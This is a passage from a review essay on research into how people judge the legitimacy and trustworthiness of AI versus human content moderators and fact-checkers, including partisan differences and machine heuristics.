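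The right to contest did matter in combination with the other factors. Legitimacy ratings were highest when an algorithm made the decision, users could contest it, and the participant liked the result. When the participant disliked the result, a contestable decision by an algorithm got significantly lower ratings. This does not fit well with the usual theory of procedural fairness, in which a chance to be heard should matter most to the people who lose. Perhaps the offer of an appeal reminds people that the machine could be wrong, which irritates them only if they think it was. An appeal may also look like extra work. This interaction among three factors comes from samples of about 300 and needs repeating before anyone designs an appeal system around it. Participants also only read that they could appeal, and did not experience a successful appeal.

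### When everyone has lost

Pan and colleagues could only compare people who agreed with a decision with people who disagreed. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) told all participants to suppose that they disagreed. Between 17 July and 23 August 2023, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans about bodies that might decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading", asking them to imagine disagreeing with each body's decision. The idea comes from James Gibson's work on courts, which defines a legitimate institution as one that people recognize as the right body to decide even when they dislike its decision.

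Each participant rated 20 of these bodies, mostly juries, on five statements adapted from Pan and colleagues, using a seven-point scale. The researchers varied who sat on the juries and, for both lay and expert juries, whether members discussed the content with one another. For lay juries, they also varied the size (3, 30 or 3,000) and whether members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning.

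| Decider | Average legitimacy rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Representative jury of 30, tested and allowed to discuss | 4.21 |
| Three domain experts, such as doctors for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, tested and allowed to discuss | 4.15 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury of three | 3.61 |
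| Nationally representative jury of three | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Unless the table states otherwise, the jurors had passed no test and decided without discussion. Three untested platform users were rated a full point below domain experts, but changes to the jury's design could close a gap of that size. Expanding a lay jury from 3 people to 30 raised its rating, as did the knowledge test and, for most juries, discussion. These gains were largely additive. Expanding the jury from 30 people to 3,000 made no difference.

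The algorithm scored only 0.19 points higher than a coin flip. Participants saw it described only as a "computer algorithm", with "NA" where the other bodies had a size, qualifications and a way of working. The researchers had expected it to do badly, so they grouped it with the coin and the chief executive. The survey took place about eight months after ChatGPT's release, and it is unclear whether "computer algorithm" made participants think of anything like a chatbot. A platform that described its system in as much detail as Martel and colleagues described their juries might get a different result.

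These results seem to support the view that who decides matters. Experts led the algorithm by 1.20 points on a scale with a range of 6, proportionally about twice the gap that Pan and colleagues found. But participants saw no posts. They had to imagine disagreeing with an unspecified decision about unspecified content, while a grid on the screen described who had made it. Someone looking at a post they find vile, or finding that one of their own has been removed, has more to think about than who made the decision. Even with attention drawn to the deciders, few bodies scored above the midpoint of 4. Martel and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the instruction to disagree, citing Pan's result on alignment.

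Whom Americans trusted also depended on their politics. Democrats rated the best version of the expert jury above the best lay jury, Republicans did the reverse, and independents rated them about equally. Republicans did not object to expertise itself, since they too preferred lay jurors who had passed the knowledge test. They seem to doubt the people chosen as experts, as they do fact-checkers. Every group rated a lay jury higher when it was large, had passed the test, and talked things over, so such a jury may be the safer choice for a platform whose users differ politically.

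If agreement matters more, it would help to know whose decisions users tend to agree with. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how an AI system, professional moderators and 863 registered users judged the same real comments from an American publisher's site. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. The AI had sorted them into those to publish and those to hold, the moderators had made the final rulings, and the users were surveyed later. Users would have published about two-thirds of the comments, and their choices were closer to the AI's than to the professionals'. The gap was particularly wide for hate speech.

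The comparison is slightly uneven, because holding a comment for review is a milder step than blocking it, and the AI's job was to sort comments, not decide their outcome. Barnoy also warns against treating any of the three as the correct standard. Still, the comparison raises the possibility that people say they prefer human moderators but agree more often with the machine. Users might then be happier with the decisions of a system they trust less. Barnoy did not ask how legitimate users found the human moderators or the AI.

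### The case for trusted institutions

Political scientists who study courts counter that an institution can fall back on diffuse support, the goodwill it has built up over the years. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) tested this in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, using an experiment within a nationally representative survey of Americans. They found that legitimacy does make people more willing to go along with a policy they object to, and that the Supreme Court is better than Congress at turning its legitimacy into acceptance. To their surprise, partisanship made no difference.

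Pan and colleagues did not test that claim, although they borrowed Gibson's questions. Their participants first encountered the "panel of experts" in a two-sentence description, so they had no existing goodwill toward it. They also rated a process, whereas Gibson's participants said whether they would go along with a decision. A user may rate an expert panel's ruling poorly and still comply with it by reposting the picture without the offending caption.

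The evidence on whether a fair procedure can produce acceptance by itself is less encouraging. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 experiments in Sweden, mostly on high school students. In some, they gave school classes the equivalent of about $290 and had each class decide whether to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The researchers knew beforehand which option each student preferred, and they varied how the class made the decision, for instance by holding a fair or an unfair vote.

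Esaiasson and colleagues find that the way a decision is made affects how fair people think it was, and that people who think it was fair are more willing to accept it. A better procedure increases acceptance only through both of these steps, and its effect shrinks at each. Getting the result they wanted makes people see the procedure as fairer, and also makes them more willing to accept the decision regardless of what they think of the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that outcome favorability is the dominant influence and that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by adjusting their procedures.

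That is compatible with Gibson's findings if a long-standing reputation can lead people to accept a decision when a well-designed procedure alone can't. Platforms can change their procedures quickly, but a reputation like the Supreme Court's took a couple of centuries to build. The Court also has symbols that platforms lack. *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting* (Gibson, Lodge and Woodson, 2014) examines how the robe, the gavel and the temple-like building help get most citizens to accept rulings they disagree with. A notification that a post has been removed has nothing comparable.

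*The costs of policy legitimation* (2023) describes how the political scientist Jeffery Mondak proposed in 1992 that legitimacy works like capital, and that a court uses some of it up whenever it persuades people to accept an unpopular ruling. If he is right, a platform that sends all its most bitter disputes to one respected body would use up the respect that made the body useful.

The claim that a trusted decider can settle disputes over moderation is therefore too strong when users know the decider only from a label. Such a decider can make a contested ruling somewhat more acceptable to both sides, but the losing side will still think much less of it than the winning side does. The claim is more plausible for an established institution, and the Oversight Board is the closest thing Meta has to one. But the Board hears few cases, and most people who lose a post never reach it. Any trust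 it earns may do little to increase trust in the AI that removed the other posts.

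## Why are machines seen as more impartial but not always more trusted?

About half of the people in Pan's study called the algorithm the most impartial of the four deciders, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy. Media researchers usually attribute such gaps to people's existing beliefs about machines. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, describe two of these beliefs. The positive machine heuristic is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, and the negative one is that they can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. Both are mental shortcuts, so someone using either judges a removal largely by whether a machine or a person made it and pays less attention to the post.

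### How one label triggers both shortcuts

In a 2008 chapter on how people judge the credibility of online information, the media psychologist S. Shyam Sundar argued that small cues in an interface bring rules of thumb to mind, and that a sign of a computer's involvement suggests objectivity. His later framework for AI, *Rise of Machine Agency*, distinguishes two routes to trust. On the cue route, people react to a sign that AI is involved, such as a label on a removal notice. On the action route, they form an opinion by using the system and influencing what it does.

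An experiment on reports of cyberbullying shows how a single cue can have opposing effects. The researchers asked 304 people to try out a chat platform where, unknown to them, all the other users were bots. An abusive user targeted about half of them, and the rest watched that user attack someone else. All of them then filed a report and saw a notice that a human, an AI or both would review it.

Compared with the human label, the AI label made people think of machines as objective, which raised their willingness to go along with the decision by 0.09 points. It also made them think of machines as rigid, which lowered the same rating by 0.08 points:

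0.09 − 0.08 = +0.01

The two effects offset each other, so the total alone would suggest that the label did nothing. But both estimates are fragile, since their 95% intervals run right up to zero. The researchers also measured the two beliefs after the event, so people who liked the process may have rated machines more favorably as a result. The effects did not cancel for every outcome. Only the positive belief made a difference to how effective participants thought reporting was and whether they would report again.

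Targets who expected an AI to review their report scored higher on the negative belief than targets who expected a human (4.77 against 4.21). Bystanders tended instead to see AI as objective, though that difference could be chance, and the researchers found no reliable overall difference between the two roles. If the pattern holds up, it matters for all the findings in the previous two sections, because almost all the participants there were bystanders. The study was written up in late 2024 or later, so its participants had probably encountered chatbots.

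### Letting users add keywords

*When AI moderates online content*, also by Molina and Sundar, reports the fullest test of the two shortcuts in content moderation. The paper appeared in July 2022, so its data predate ChatGPT. The 676 participants, all in the United States, believed they were helping to test a moderation system still in development. They read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then one of four posts with a decision attached.

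The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or both had supposedly made the decision, and whether the post was flagged. Participants also got either no explanation, a list of words that the system treated as signs of a violation, or the same list with the option to suggest words to add. This gave 18 combinations, with about 38 people in each.

On average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. Those who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted it more, and those who thought machines couldn't make subjective judgments trusted it less. With about 225 people per source, the experiment could have missed an average difference smaller than roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

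Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that inviting users to suggest terms raised their trust in the AI, and that people who added their own terms to its list trusted it as much as a human editor. The researchers attribute the increase to a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having some influence over the system. This is an example of Sundar's action route. There may also be a simpler reason. If people mainly worry that a machine won't understand slang or context, letting them add the missing word directly addresses that worry.

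Similarly, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people making forecasts will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. If slight control is enough, the feeling of taking part may matter more than any effect on the result. A platform could then gain trust by asking users for suggestions, even if nobody read them.

The design is also dated. A keyword list fairly represented some moderation software in 2022, but a language model responds to the whole post and has no such list to show. The nearest equivalent today might be letting users explain a post's context before the system decides, which would at least give it information it could use.

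*Human vs. Machine*, an article from Unitary, which sells moderation software, suggests that platforms could draw attention to the positive traits people associate with machines. That might well raise trust, but it would do so whether or not the system had those traits.

### Who trusts an AI moderator more

In their companion paper, Molina and Sundar examined which people apply which shortcut. The set-up and number of participants match those of the keyword experiment, so the participants are probably the same 676 people rather than an independent confirming sample.

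People who distrust other people trusted the AI more. In Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Sundar attributes this to their view of machines as accurate, objective and free from ideological bias. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which the researchers suggest may come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced technology users ("power users") trusted it less because they doubted that machines could detect the nuances of language. Fear of AI also helped predict which mental shortcut people used.

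If distrust of people predicts trust in AI, part of AI's appeal is that it isn't a person. Someone who thinks Facebook's reviewers are politically biased may welcome an algorithm without having any particular opinion of algorithms. That trust could disappear quickly if the same person decided that the company's staff had built their own opinions into the software.

The finding about conservatives already looks unstable. In the Rutgers surveys, Republicans were less confident than Democrats in November 2024 that AI acts in the public interest, but more confident by the summer of 2026. The surveys asked a different question from Molina and Sundar's, but a reversal in under two years suggests that ideology affects trust in AI through people's opinions of whoever seems to control it at the time.

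These findings are also correlations. The researchers asked about personality and politics after the demonstration, so the post and the decision may have influenced the answers. I would also be cautious about the practical advice. Molina suggests highlighting AI's accuracy to people who already think well of machines, while Sundar wants people with too much faith in AI to learn about its limits. Sundar's advice is better if the aim is for people to trust the system as much as it deserves.

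### Aversion, appreciation and the kind of task

Molina and Sundar's participants had never seen their AI moderator make a mistake. Mistakes are central to algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people used application files to forecast how well MBA students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 practice forecasts, with the right answers shown afterward. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

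Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat their own forecasts. They conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The article came out online in November 2014, long before today's chatbots.

Other researchers often cite this work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human. Their own experiments, run before the end of 2018, found a preference for algorithms. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true figure, but half of the participants thought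 it came from an algorithm and half thought it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward it:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would therefore move up 9 pounds if the advice came from the algorithm and 6 if it came from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result. The power users in Molina and Sundar's study were similarly skeptical, but with better reason, because moderation software in 2022 often missed context.

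So people may start out well disposed toward an algorithm and turn against it once they see it fail. In moderation, an algorithm's errors are easier to see than its successes. A user whose harmless photo disappears knows about the error and may post a screenshot of the notice, but other users don't see the thousands of scams that the same system removed correctly. Human moderators' errors are also more visible than their successes, but if Dietvorst and colleagues are right, people forgive humans more easily.

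Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) also found, in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increases their trust. In a summary for practitioners, *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that people think machines have logic but not emotion or intuition. Other researchers similarly distinguish mechanical tasks, which follow rules, from human tasks, which require intuition and a feel for social situations.

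Moderation includes mechanical tasks, such as checking whether an image matches a database of banned material, and tasks that require judgment, such as deciding whether a joke is cruel. How people see the work therefore depends a lot on how a platform describes it. "Our system enforces our rules" sounds mechanical even when a rule forbids "degrading" language and somebody has to decide what counts as degrading.

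According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants found that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to be personalized. Otherwise, they prefer a human. MIT Sloan reports that coders rated each task on both conditions, which is better than inferring people's beliefs from the preferences those beliefs are supposed to explain.

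### One borderline post, four judgments

In the earlier example, a Facebook user writes a post using a slur against their own group, and a bystander learns that an AI removed it. She may rate the AI as highly impartial because she is confident that it holds no grudge against the writer and would have removed the same words from anyone's account.

A user who receives a hate speech notice for a joke about her own community may see the AI as impartial and still distrust it for three reasons. She may doubt its competence, because the words look the same whether the writer is reclaiming them or attacking someone. She may doubt that anyone is accountable, since she can't tell who would have to explain or correct a mistake. And she may feel that nobody cared what it is like to receive such a notice.

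She might rate a human reviewer the opposite way. A reviewer could be prejudiced, but could also get the joke, answer to a supervisor and feel some sympathy for the writer. These are expectations about people in general, and a contractor with a strict rulebook and a few seconds per post may not meet any of them.

In this case the AI's impartiality may even cause the error. Removing the same word from every account is fair only if the speaker's identity doesn't matter, and here it is decisive. A reviewer who considered identity would make a better decision, but would look less neutral to anyone who saw only that one person's post stayed up while another's was removed.

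The positive shortcut is usually described as a single belief that machines are accurate and free from bias, but a newer scale partly separates the two. *Machine heuristic* (2024) surveyed 1,129 people in three rounds and found six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. A person can think a machine is both fair and rigid, as the bystander above does.

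When a comment was ambiguous, Ozanne's participants found the AI as objective as other users but less accountable. In a passage that Unitary quotes, the researchers suggest that ambiguity raises questions about "whose interests and values it reflects".

### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory with one shortcut for trust and another for distrust can explain any result. If people trust AI more, the positive shortcut was stronger; if they trust it less, the negative one was; and if there is no difference, the two canceled out. Researchers have not been good at predicting which result would occur. Gonçalves, Pan and the team that ran the six experiments published in 2021 all had expectations that did not hold up. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict one of their results, the researchers expected participants to show aversion to algorithms, but participants had shown appreciation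 for them.

Researchers can test the theory by measuring people's beliefs independently of the decision. An earlier privacy experiment did something similar. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic were more willing to give personal information to a machine, but no more willing to give it to a human. We would expect this result if the belief is specifically about machines.

In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a tweet making a factual claim, labeled as coming from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic found the tweets more credible, objective and accurate. The label had no significant effect in the full sample, and in a post hoc analysis it mattered only among people who endorsed the heuristic strongly. The scale used to measure endorsement may partly measure how readily someone believes things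 in general.

In *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), an interview from November 2024, Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, notes that the machine heuristic conflicts with an older theory. That theory holds that people who aren't paying attention treat computers as if they were people. The machine heuristic predicts that they treat computers differently from people, because mental shortcuts are supposed to work best then. Lee proposes that the heuristic operates only when people are thinking about the source, which happens when something violates their expectations.

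The competing accounts make different predictions about moderation:

| Account | Clear abuse | Ambiguous post | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machine heuristics | AI trusted more, less or equally | AI trusted more, less or equally | Which belief comes to mind |
| Algorithm aversion | No penalty for AI | Penalty if people think it made a mistake | Seeing the algorithm fail |
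| Task objectivity | AI trusted about as much as a human | AI trusted less | How subjective the task seems |
| Capability and personalization | AI preferred if people think it more capable | Human preferred | Whether the case needs individual attention |
| Lee's model | No difference | Difference if the decision is surprising | Whether people think about the source |

Every account below the top row fits what Ozanne and colleagues found, so repeating their experiment wouldn't show which is right. Testing the removal of an obviously harmless post, such as a birthday greeting, would be more informative. If the task's subjectivity is what matters, people should blame AI no more than a human, because the case requires no subtle judgment. Algorithm aversion predicts that they will blame AI more. Lee's model predicts that the AI or human label will matter because the removal is surprising, but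 it doesn't necessarily predict in which direction.

### Have chatbots changed the shortcuts?

Most of the theory dates from when "AI" meant a program that matched words or ranked posts. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to the alternative. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone judging the alternative would give a higher rating than someone judging the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

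That aversion has been shrinking and is close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic experiments. But people reacted more negatively to AI in public safety than in business, and moderation is arguably more like public safety.

Newer experiments have found similar results. In a preregistered online experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and did not systematically favor the human answers. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted toward it, but many others did not change their preference.

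None of these studies concerned moderation, but the change in competence judgments is directly relevant to it. Power users were skeptical in 2022 because they believed machines can't understand nuance, and people who have since had a chatbot explain a joke have reason to revise that belief. Using chatbots teaches people much less about who is accountable when content is wrongly removed.

The positive shortcut may be weakening too. Most Americans in YouGov's spring 2026 poll had little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions. This is consistent with Pan's ranking, because people can see AI as the least biased of four deciders and still think it is biased. But if doubts about competence fade while doubts about bias grow, the pattern in Pan's study could reverse, and people could see AI moderators as capable but suspect them of bias.

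## Are fact-checks more convincing when they come from AI?

To accept a fact-check, readers have to stop believing something, often something they would like to be true, whereas a removal notice only requires them to accept that a post has gone. People see machines as impartial but poor at judgment, so they might accept a correction more easily from a program because it belongs to no political party, or they might dismiss it because they don't expect a program to understand politics.

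Some experiments on this question measure whether people trust the checker, others whether people believe the claim less afterward or would still share it. A reader may think a checker is biased and still doubt the claim, or know a story is false and share it for a laugh. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, found only a weak link between how much people trusted a post and how willing they were to share it (a rank correlation of 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match). So a survey in which people prefer human fact-checkers doesn't contradict an experiment in which AI labels do more to stop people sharing.

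### Trust in the checker

When asked directly, people rate fact-checking labels from professionals highest. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, showed 1,003 American adults an example of a fact-checking label in March 2022, then asked how effective they thought labels from different sources were and how much confidence they had in them. On a seven-point scale, labels from independent fact-checkers averaged 4.24, those from news organizations 4.12, those from algorithms 4.02 and those from other users 3.88.

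Respondents rated labels from fact-checkers higher than labels from algorithms, but the difference, though statistically significant, was only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The respondent's party explained roughly 6% of the variation in ratings, compared with roughly 1% for the source of the label. Republicans gave lower ratings than Democrats to every kind of label, including those from algorithms, so in early 2022 they don't seem to have regarded algorithms as the neutral alternative. But respondents were rating types of label in the abstract, without seeing a claim they might want to believe, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

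In a newer experiment, however, participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, randomly assigned 291 American adults to see posts that either an AI or a human fact-checker had flagged as false. The flag cited information that contradicted the post (evidence-based), pointed to suspicious wording (feature-based), or gave no reason ("black box"). According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, the researchers think the positive and negative machine heuristics offset each other, as in the university's earlier work on moderation.

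Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale signs in the language of a post, and humans better at checking a claim against several sources. This makes it hard to decide which explanation to put on a label. Participants understood the evidence-based explanation better than the one about wording, but it was also more likely to remind them that machines lack judgment, presumably because they associate weighing evidence with people. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Balancing Artificial Intelligence and Human Expertise*, similarly suggest, based on experiments in Korea and the United States, that AI's apparent objectivity helps it most with straightforward news.

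Liao's experiment had about 145 people per source, so it could have missed a difference smaller than roughly a third of a standard deviation. That threshold is twice the gap in the 2022 survey, so the experiment doesn't show that the professionals' small lead has disappeared. Participants' idea of how AI and humans divide the work is also out of date. Language models with web search now routinely gather and compare sources, and Sundar, one of the researchers, argues that AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than humans, "despite what people think".

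### AI as an apolitical referee

Average trust may be the wrong measure if the main problem with fact-checks is that people accept the ones they like. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence, or its source, by whether it supports what one already believes. If a fact-checker rules that a damaging story about Democrats is false, Democrats will tend to find the ruling credible and Republicans will tend to find it slanted. The reverse will tend to happen when the story is about a Republican. The idea of AI as an apolitical referee is that this partisan gap should be smaller when people think a machine made the ruling, because a machine has no side to favor.

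Myojung Chung, Won-Ki Moon and S. Mo Jones-Jang tested the idea in a paper published in September 2023. They showed 645 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans a Facebook post containing misinformation about one of the two parties. Participants then read a message saying that the post had been checked and was false. It credited human experts, a crowd of users, an AI, or experts and AI together. According to University of Florida's *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process*, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and objective the message was.

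People trusted human experts most overall, yet discounted them when they disliked the verdict. The partisan gap in ratings was significantly smaller when fact-checks were attributed to AI or the crowd, though participants also considered the crowd the least reliable source, which slightly undercuts its success. Attributing fact-checks jointly to AI and experts mostly undid the benefit. The Institute for Public Relations reports that partisan bias remained evident under the joint label, and the University of Florida's account adds that only people who strongly believed AI is fair showed much less of it.

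A smaller gap sounds like a gain, but it can come about in two ways. People who dislike a verdict may find it more credible, or people who like it may find it less credible. Made-up numbers show why the difference matters:

| Source | Rating by people who like the verdict | Rating by people who dislike it | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| AI | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

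In this example the AI wins over a few opponents and loses more supporters. Supporters in the experiment must also have found the fact-check somewhat less convincing when it came from AI, because the human source had both the higher average rating and the wider gap between the two sides. The averages don't show whether opponents found the AI's version more convincing. The loss among supporters was probably slight, since the AI label did not compromise credibility according to the University of Florida's summary, but it shows that an AI label can narrow the partisan gap without making a fact-check more persuasive.

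Related experiments had similar results, but they are not fully independent confirmation, because Moon worked on both and Chung and Jones-Jang worked on the first. Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, found that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning about COVID-19 corrections. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, extended the test to false stories on Twitter about climate change, nuclear energy and COVID-19. Each story accused one of the parties of something discreditable, such as hiding the dangers of nuclear waste, and was followed by a fact-check that cited either human scientists or an AI. Partisan bias had less effect on people's ratings and acceptance of the fact-check when the source was AI.

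In University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants were more likely to rate an AI's fact-check as balanced, even when it cleared the other party. They also trusted a story that suited their own party less after an AI refuted it. The researchers suggest that people see AI as objective yet flawed, which interrupts their habit of asking whether a story feels true for someone like them. This is plausible, but an experiment that varies only the label can't show how people reasoned.

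*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,978 people, who read fact-checks identified as either human work or AI-assisted. Republicans saw less political bias in the fact-checks when they knew AI was involved, but only in some cases.

### Belief in the claim

Chae and Tewksbury also found that reading the fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones. This held when people knew that AI was involved, even if they didn't particularly like AI. Neither kind of fact-check changed how people felt about the politician who made the claim or how competent they thought the politician was. Readers can accept that a statement is false without thinking less of the person who said it, which may be one reason fact-checks provoke less resistance than one would expect.

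Horne's experiment gives the clearest comparison of sources. In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 2,049 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter each rated eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the others, every false post carried a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. The AI warning lowered it most, by a modest margin, followed by warnings from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. The AI and fact-checker warnings also reduced people's willingness to share the most, while warnings from other users had no significant effect on sharing.

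AI's advantage came from people who distrust news organizations. The AI warning worked significantly better than any of the others among them, but all four worked about equally well among people who trust the news media. Fact-checking grew out of journalism, so people who think journalists are slanted have a reason to discount it, and they may be less suspicious of an "AI tool". In the 2022 survey, however, people who distrust the news media had a lower opinion than others did of both algorithmic labels and fact-checkers' labels, by about the same amount. Opinions may have changed once people had used chatbots, or people who say they have a low opinion of algorithms may still respond when one flags a post.

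Political leaning did not reliably change the results, but only 418 participants called themselves conservative, about 84 in each group, which is too few to test this well. Conservatives seemed to respond more to AI and less to the platform, but these differences could have been due to chance.

Horne put warnings only on false posts, so every warning in his experiment was correct. Early tests of real chatbots had less favorable results. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5 and some with fact-checks written by people. They measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's had no significant effect.

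The study by DeVerna and colleagues is now mostly of historical interest, and it did not test the effect of labels. The researchers did not tell participants who had written the human fact-checks, and the texts differed greatly in quality. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false and was unsure about the rest. Readers followed these poor answers. Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called it false, and belief in a false headline rose by about 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about it.

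### Do conservatives respond to AI fact-checks?

If AI can act as an apolitical referee, it should be most useful with people who think human fact-checkers are biased against them, who in the United States are mainly Republicans. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side. The results of two sets of experiments appear to conflict on whether attributing fact-checks to AI overcomes this distrust.

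In one study, Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher tested fact-checks on 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, using news from 2020 and 2022. According to Leeds School of Business' *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, participants saw posts on climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes, and said how believable each post was and whether they would comment on it or share it. An AI, a human or nobody had fact-checked each post, and its source had a high or a low reputation. Shan (2024) reports in *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, that among progressives, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news, and engagement with it, more than human ones did. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. Thatcher's explanation is that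 conservatives trust humans because they are familiar and predictable.

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann studied only Republicans. Between 8 and 16 September 2025, 1,450 of them scrolled through 17 invented posts in a Facebook-like feed, where they could react, comment or repost as they would in real life. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false or misleading and 5 true. Each false or misleading post was equally likely to carry no label, a label from independent fact-checkers, a label from other users or a label from AI. The main analysis covers the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post.

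| Label on a false post | Engagement | Change from no label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Independent fact-checkers | 56.5% | −1.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Other users | 55.4% | −2.1 |
| AI | 55.2% | −2.3 |

AI labels reduced engagement by 1.3 points more than fact-checkers' labels did, the opposite of what Hegemann had predicted. The result held when she included people who never engaged and when she weighted the sample to match Republicans nationally. The weighting matters because her participants were much younger than Republican voters in general and more of them were women. The advantage of users' labels over fact-checkers' was less robust. Labels of any kind also helped people tell true posts from false ones. Engagement with true posts was 1.5 points higher than with false posts without labels, and 4.4 points higher with them.

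The effects are real but tiny. Republicans engaged in some way with 575 of every 1,000 false posts they saw without a label, compared with 552 of every 1,000 with a fact-check label attributed to AI.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hegemann recruited no Democrats, so her data cannot show whether progressives would have responded even more strongly to AI, as they did for Shan and colleagues. The results disagree only on whether conservatives respond more to AI than to human fact-checkers, probably because the effect is so small. A difference of 1.3 points is about a fortieth of a standard deviation. An experiment with 370 people is far too small to detect that, so its finding that conservatives reacted "about the same" to both is what one would expect if Hegemann is right. The small sample is also a reason for some caution about the advantage of AI among progressives.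 Dividing 370 people by country, politics and six versions of a post leaves about 15 in each group if nobody rated more than one version, and significant effects in groups that small tend to shrink when the experiment is repeated.

Timing may also have played a part. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false news. Between that study and Hegemann's, chatbots became ordinary tools, and Meta dropped fact-checkers in the United States in January 2025 after years of Republican complaints. AI labels came out ahead in September 2025 partly because fact-checkers' labels had almost no effect, which could happen even if nobody thought especially well of the AI labels. Only an experiment that repeated the 2020 wording could separate a rise in trust in AI from a fall in trust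 in fact-checkers.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher asked people how believable a post was and what they intended to do. Hegemann recorded clicks, which could include comments objecting to the post, and did not ask whether people believed Trump's statements. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher also found that a source's reputation mattered a good deal to conservatives. Hegemann's posts all came from fellow partisans quoting Trump, their party's leader, so they could not show how conservatives respond to claims from sources they regard less highly.

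Horne's result suggests that both experiments may have grouped people by politics when AI's advantage actually depends on distrust of the news media. If so, the advantage would appear among conservatives in a sample where most of them distrust the media, and disappear in one where they don't. Britain, where half of Thatcher's question was asked, has a different press and different party attitudes to it. Neither experiment reported results by media trust, so this explanation remains a guess.

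### What happens when people hear how accurate the system is

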